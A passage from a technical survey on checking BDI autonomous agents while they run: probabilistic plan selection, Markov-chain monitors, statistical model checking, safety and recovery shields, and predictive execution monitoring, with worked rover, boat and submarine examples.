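Restricting the actions can also prevent useful repairs. If the route from waypoint 1 to waypoint 4 closed as well, the restricted rover could not leave waypoint 1, and `mission1` would fail. The safety proof would still hold, because a rover stuck at waypoint 1 cannot enter waypoint 3. To show that a new plan completes the mission, the developer has to check that plan, including what happens if one of its actions fails.

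## Checks made while the agent runs

A check made while the agent runs can start from the agent's current configuration instead of one the developer chose in advance. Some methods reuse a model built before deployment to predict what may happen next. Others need no model and test each step against a rule just before the agent carries it out.

### Choosing a plan by its chance of success

LISA (Limited Instruction Set Agent) is a BDI architecture for autonomous vehicles that can use a model checker to select plans. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016), in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, designed it as a simpler version of Jason, a widely used implementation of AgentSpeak. A Jason agent handles one event and carries out one action per reasoning cycle, so it has to choose which event and which intention come next. LISA handles all events and advances every adopted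 plan in each cycle, so it only has to choose between plans when several apply to the same event, which keeps the model smaller.

Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, describe how the agent makes that choice:

1. Before deployment, a script translates the agent's program into a PRISM model. The model has a variable for each belief and a variable for each plan, which records how far the agent has got in that plan.
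2. PRISM builds the transition system.
3. When several plans apply during the mission, the agent loads its current state into the model.
4. PRISM computes the probability of success for each applicable plan.
5. The agent adopts the plan with the highest probability.

The model records the progress of every plan, so the current state includes the agent's intentions. An analyst who updates the starting state by hand can easily leave these out.

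The 2016 paper gives the example of a boat that explores two areas, A and B, block by block. A block takes one unit of fuel in good weather and two in bad weather, and moving between the areas takes one unit. In the sample program, the weather at each step has a 10 percent chance of being bad. Suppose the boat is in area A, where the weather has just turned bad. Each area has one block left to explore, and the boat can use four units of fuel before it has to head home.

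- If it stays, it uses two units on the block in A and one on the move, so it needs good weather in B. The probability of success is 0.9.
- If it goes to B first and returns to A afterwards, it uses two units on the moves, so it needs good weather for both blocks. The probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

LISA would therefore stay in A. This calculation assumes that the boat finishes the block in B before it returns. The sample program instead treats later decisions about switching areas as random, although the real agent would again pick the better option. The computed probabilities can be too low as a result, so the agent may rank its plans in the wrong order. An MDP, which the 2018 version also supports, avoids this problem because the checker can assume the best choice at each later decision.

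In the 2018 paper, Izzo and colleagues measured how much computation the check required on a laptop, using a model of a mine-hunting boat with ten plans. The check calculated the lowest probability of completing the mission within 100 steps.

| Model | States | Time to build | Time for one query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | 270,268 | 38.1 s | 1.9 s | 0.6357 |
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38.1 s | 2.1 s | 0.6389 |

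The boat needs to build the model only once, so each query during the mission would take about two seconds. That is fast enough for deciding whether to go back for a missed area but too slow for collision avoidance, which the design leaves to separate control software. Izzo and colleagues do not report a mission in which the boat selected its plans this way.

If an earlier check left the choice of plan open and proved a property over all paths, the property still holds when LISA chooses the plan, because LISA selects only applicable plans. Whether it selects the best one depends on the probabilities the designer supplies for every perception and every action's result. For example, the mine-hunting program gives rough seas a probability of 0.5. If the sea is rough more often than that, the boat may choose a worse plan, and the error would not show in the result.

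### Following the agent through a Markov chain

Farrell and colleagues propose a monitor that keeps an agent's supervisors informed of its current chance of success. Their method has two steps before deployment and four during operation:

1. The developer models the agent in a probabilistic language, such as the version of CAN that Archibald and colleagues used for the packing robot.
2. A tool explores everything the model can do and stores the result as a Markov chain.
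3. While the agent runs, a monitor collects data such as system logs, without interfering.
4. The monitor matches the data to events in the model, which gives the path the agent has taken so far.
5. It updates the chain's transitions to reflect that path.
6. A model checker computes the probability of interest from the updated chain and reports it.

If the result is inconclusive, the agent carries on and the monitor tries again with more data.

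The submarine shows what an operator might see. Suppose it picks each depth with equal probability and the log contains the following events.

| Latest event | Probability of mission success |
|---|---|
| The mission begins | 0.38 |
| The submarine selects the high scan | 0.69 |
| The scan finds the pipe | 0.77 |
| The submarine selects the high survey | 0.60 |
| The thruster still works after the survey | 1 |

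The drop from 0.77 to 0.60 appears before the submarine starts the survey, so an operator could still intervene.

Farrell and colleagues do not specify how the fifth step changes the transitions. A simple way would be to give each observed transition a probability of 1 and its alternatives 0. This works for the submarine, which never returns to an earlier state. But suppose a patrol robot has a 10 percent chance of getting stuck in a doorway on each round. After one safe pass, the updated chain would put that chance at 0 for all later rounds. The monitor can avoid this error by moving the starting state to the current one and leaving the probabilities alone. If the model checker has already computed a value for every state, the monitor can look up the value for the current state, and mainly has to match the log to the model.

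The method is still hard to evaluate. The 2025 paper is a three-page extended abstract without measurements, and no fuller version appears to have been published. In it, Farrell and colleagues say that they have made significant progress on an implementation and are still analysing its efficiency. They cite the 2022 drone study by Archibald and colleagues to support their claim of very low overhead, but that study timed checks of finished models and did not match logs to a model during operation.

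The abstract also does not specify what the monitor should do when an event matches no state in the model. This would happen if the commuter lost its belief about the strike after selecting the bus, or if an agent carried out a plan it had acquired after the check. The monitor could usefully warn that the model no longer applies, but it could not give a probability. The developer would then have to extend the model and explore it again. Farrell and colleagues mention a 2012 method by Forejt and others that reuses earlier results after a small change to a model, such as a new device joining a network, but they do not include it in their own method.

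A related monitor for agents based on language models, *ProbGuard* (2025), uses a Markov chain learned from data. The chain describes each state only by the conditions that appear in the safety specification. At every decision step, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from the current state and intervenes if this is below a threshold. Learning the chain avoids having to derive it from the agent's program, but the chain may lack behaviour that did not occur in the data. The monitor can also treat two situations with different risks as the same state if the specification does not distinguish them.

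### Estimating a probability from sampled runs

Statistical model checking, which samples runs instead of exploring them all, uses the share of runs that meet the requirement as its estimate of the probability. According to a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate is within *ε* of the true probability with confidence 1 − *δ* if the number of runs is at least

ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

For 95 percent confidence, 738 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.05, and 18,445 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. These numbers do not depend on how many states the model has, so the method can handle models that are too large to explore.

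A developer who samples runs instead of searching them exhaustively gives up certainty. If a task fails in one run out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure, which an exhaustive search would find. Farrell and colleagues reject sampling for this reason. Sampling also needs a probability for every choice the agent makes, so it cannot by itself show that a task succeeds whichever plans the agent selects.

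A robot may also have time for only a few samples. *Probabilistic Hybrid Action Models for Predicting Concurrent Percept-driven Robot Behavior* (2011) describes an office courier robot that simulated its plans while it worked. A simulated run contained hundreds of events and could take up to a second, mostly because the robot recorded the full state of its program at each moment. With ten samples, a robot has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing a flaw that affects half of all runs, but only a 40 percent chance of seeing one that affects one run in twenty. The courier could reliably detect only flaws that were likely to occur, but it still outperformed controllers that made no predictions.

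### Shields that block a step

A shield compares the agent's next step with a rule and blocks the step if it would break the rule, so it does not need to predict the rest of the mission. In *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2022) attach shields to individual plans. The developer writes a temporal formula above a plan, and a software library turns it into a monitor that reads the plan's events one at a time. For a safety property, the monitor can report only "violated" or "inconclusive", because a run that has been safe so far may still violate the property later.

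Ferrando and Cardoso, in *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, give the full method:

1. When the agent selects a shielded plan, it starts the monitor with an empty history.
2. Before each action, belief change or subgoal in the plan, the shield tests whether adding it to the history would violate the formula.
3. If not, the agent carries out the step.
4. If so, the shield blocks the step, and the agent undoes what it has done since the plan began, in reverse order.
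5. The agent pursues the same goal again, leaving out the plans it has already tried.
6. If no other plan is available, the goal fails and the agent's ordinary failure handling takes over.

A shield keeps testing its formula until the plan ends, whereas the agent tests a context condition only when selecting a plan. The shield's formula can also refer to actions and to the order of events.

The agent can undo a belief change automatically, but the developer has to supply a list of opposites for actions, such as driving back after driving forward. Some actions, such as sending a message, may have no opposite. The agent also undoes only the shielded plan's own steps, even if other plans or agents have changed things in the meantime.

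### A rover that detects radiation too late

Ferrando and Cardoso demonstrate the method with a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste at waypoints 1 and 3. Its first plan takes the short route through waypoint 2, and its second goes through waypoint 4. The first plan's shield requires that the perceived radiation level always be low.

Suppose the radiation at waypoint 2 is high. The rover drives there and measures it, and the plan's next steps would record the reading as a belief. The shield blocks this, so the rover drives back to waypoint 1 and takes the other route:

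```
Without the shield:  1 ──> 2 ──> 3
With the shield:     1 ──> 2 ──> 1 ──> 4 ──> 3
```

The shield stops the rover from continuing through the radiation, but the rover has already been exposed to it. A rule against driving to waypoint 2 would have prevented the exposure, but the developer would have needed to know about the radiation in advance.

Only the first plan in the printed program has a shield, so nothing would stop the rover if it found high radiation at waypoint 4. The rover also does not learn from the failure, because the blocked step would have recorded the high reading. Its list of failed plans applies only to the current intention, so on its next mission it could drive to waypoint 2 again.

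A shield requires no earlier check and works from any starting state, but it changes what the agent does. Model checking the two inspection plans without the shield would show that the rover never returns to waypoint 1 after leaving it, but the shielded rover does return. Results for the unshielded agent therefore may not hold for the shielded one, so the developer would need to add the shield to the model and check again.

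The experiments used dummy actions to measure the computing time that shields add. Adding the shield code to about 1,000 plans took less than half a second. For a single shielded plan, the extra running time was noticeable and grew in proportion to the number of steps tested. Nested plans had the highest overhead, because every step inside them must also pass the shields of all the plans above. For example, ten separate plans with 50 steps each need 500 tests, but if each plan calls the next and all have shields, the total is 2,750. Ferrando and Cardoso consider this much nesting unlikely in practice. They did not measure how often shields prevent violations or how often the agent finds a successful alternative.

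### Suspending a plan until a conflict ends

In the 2023 version, a shield observes only the events of its own plan. Ferrando and Cardoso, in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (2025), let it also observe events from the agent's other plans and from other agents. When a violation occurs, the new version suspends the intention instead of making the plan fail, so the agent can continue later from the same point. The new shields cover beliefs and goals but not actions, because the effects of actions are often hard to reverse.

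If the plan's next step would break the rule, the shield delays that step until the rule allows it. For example, a rule may require that the belief *c*, which comes from another agent, follows immediately after the belief *b*. If the plan adds *b* and its next step is to pursue a subgoal, the shield delays that step until *c* arrives.

If an outside event has already broken the rule, the agent creates a recovery shield, which specifies when the intention may resume. It finds the first event at which the history violates the rule, then requires the opposite of that event and of every later one. Suppose the violation begins when another agent adds the belief *c*, and the belief *d* disappears before the agent suspends the plan. The recovery condition is

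◇(−*c*) ∧ ◇(+*d*)

which means that *c* must eventually disappear and *d* must eventually return. Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that such a condition may be stricter than necessary. If *d* has nothing to do with the rule and never comes back, the intention remains suspended forever. An earlier verdict that the task eventually succeeds may then no longer hold.

The case study has three agents: a human, an assistant and a dentist. The human asks the assistant to book an appointment for 15:00, and a second later reports that this time is blocked. The assistant's shield forbids adding the belief `blocked(15)` during the booking, so the assistant suspends its plan. The recovery condition is that this belief disappears. Five seconds later, the human withdraws the conflicting commitment, and the assistant resumes and completes the booking.

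The shield may act too late here as well. In the printed program, the assistant sends its request to the dentist at the start of the plan, before the human blocks the time. The suspended part only waits for the dentist's confirmation and announces the result. If the human had kept the other commitment, the dentist could still have booked the appointment.

Another problem is that the published rules, applied literally, would suspend the plan again when the assistant resumes. The safety shield receives the assistant's complete history, which still includes the addition of `blocked(15)`, and no later event can undo the violation of a safety property. Since Ferrando and Cardoso report that the booking succeeds, their prototype presumably ignores the old violation. They say that meeting the recovery condition re-establishes the violated property, but omit the proof for lack of space. A developer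 could avoid this problem with a rule that forbids the assistant's own next step while the time is blocked, because the shield can stop that step before a violation occurs.

The 2025 paper has no performance measurements, and its method assumes that the agent can observe every event relevant to the shield. If the assistant never receives the message about the blocked time, its shield cannot react. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2026) extends run-time verification to monitors with incomplete information and demonstrates this on robotic systems, but it does not give a recovery procedure for BDI agents.

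### Looking further ahead

A shield that tests only the next step cannot warn the agent about a problem several steps away. In *Robots Predictive Execution Monitoring in BDI Recipes*, Barkan and Kaminka describe a Mars rover that must visit three sites and drill at the last one. If the drill breaks on the way to the first site, most BDI systems would notice only when the rover arrived at the third site and tried to select the drilling step.

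White, Tate and Rovatsos (2017) gave BDI agents knowledge of their own capabilities so that they could anticipate threats to a plan and change it before it failed. In an environment with random events, these agents achieved more goals than agents that only reacted to failures, and the advantage grew as harmful failures became more likely.

Barkan and Kaminka's algorithm starts from the agent's plan, its current position in the plan, and its current beliefs, and searches the possible ways of continuing. For each step, it needs the beliefs required to start the step, the conditions under which the step ends, and the beliefs the step might change. It does not need the new values of those beliefs, which it marks as unknown. The algorithm removes any branch of the plan that appears in no possible continuation.

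For the rover, the broken drill makes the belief `drill_works` false. If no earlier step can change this belief, the drilling step is impossible on every continuation, and the rover detects this immediately. If the plan includes a repair attempt, the value becomes unknown after that step. The algorithm treats an unknown value as acceptable, so it never removes a branch that could still succeed, but it would give no warning if the repair had almost no chance of working. When Barkan and Kaminka instead counted unknown values as failures, the algorithm nearly always predicted that the entire plan would fail.

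### The cost of looking ahead

The search can become very large even when the plan's steps are in a fixed order. Barkan and Kaminka (2019), in *Towards Predictive Execution Monitoring in BDI Recipes*, consider a sequence of *n* steps, each of which can end in *t* ways. A drive might end because the rover has arrived, its battery is low or a wheel is stuck. Each ending leaves different beliefs behind, so the first step creates up to *t* possibilities, the second multiplies them by *t*, and so on up to the last step. The number of paths to search is at most

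*t*^(*n* − 1)

With three possible endings, a sequence of 10 steps has up to 19,683 paths, and a sequence of 20 can have more than a billion. The number can be higher because the algorithm in the longer paper also covers cases where several ending conditions become true together. Three conditions have seven nonempty combinations, which would give up to about 40 million paths for 10 steps.

If the plan also branches, the number of routes through it can grow exponentially, and each route has its own set of possible beliefs. Barkan and Kaminka therefore describe the worst-case running time as super-exponential, and loops and subplans increase it further.

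Of the three ways tried to reduce the search, the most effective was merging paths that reach the same step with the same beliefs, since the same things can happen afterwards on each path.

To test these methods, Barkan and Kaminka generated random plans of different sizes and ran each method 675 times, with a limit of one hour per run. The experiments used more than 4,000 hours of computing time. Without reduction, even some of the smaller plans did not finish in three hours. When each step had only one ending condition, merging paths allowed all 25 runs on 40-step plans to finish within the hour. With 3,906 steps, very few runs finished. Adding alternatives at each level slowed the search more than adding levels.

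BDI plans in the research literature have between a few dozen and well over a hundred steps, so the results for 40 steps are relevant to real systems. But an hour is a long time limit for a monitor, because the rover might reach the third site before the search finished. Looking up a value computed before deployment would be faster, but it would work only if the model included a broken drill.

Simulating only one continuation takes less computation. The robot architecture in *Implementing BDI Continual Temporal Planning for Robotic Agents* repeatedly simulates its current plan from the current state, assuming that each action has its expected effect. It predicts a failure if an action's preconditions are false when the simulation reaches it, or if the plan no longer achieves the goal. This would reveal the rover's broken drill at once, but not a failure that depends on an action going wrong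 later. The robot also commits to its next few actions, so it can't avoid a failure predicted during them. If the simulation predicts a failure after those actions, the robot looks for a new plan that starts where they end.
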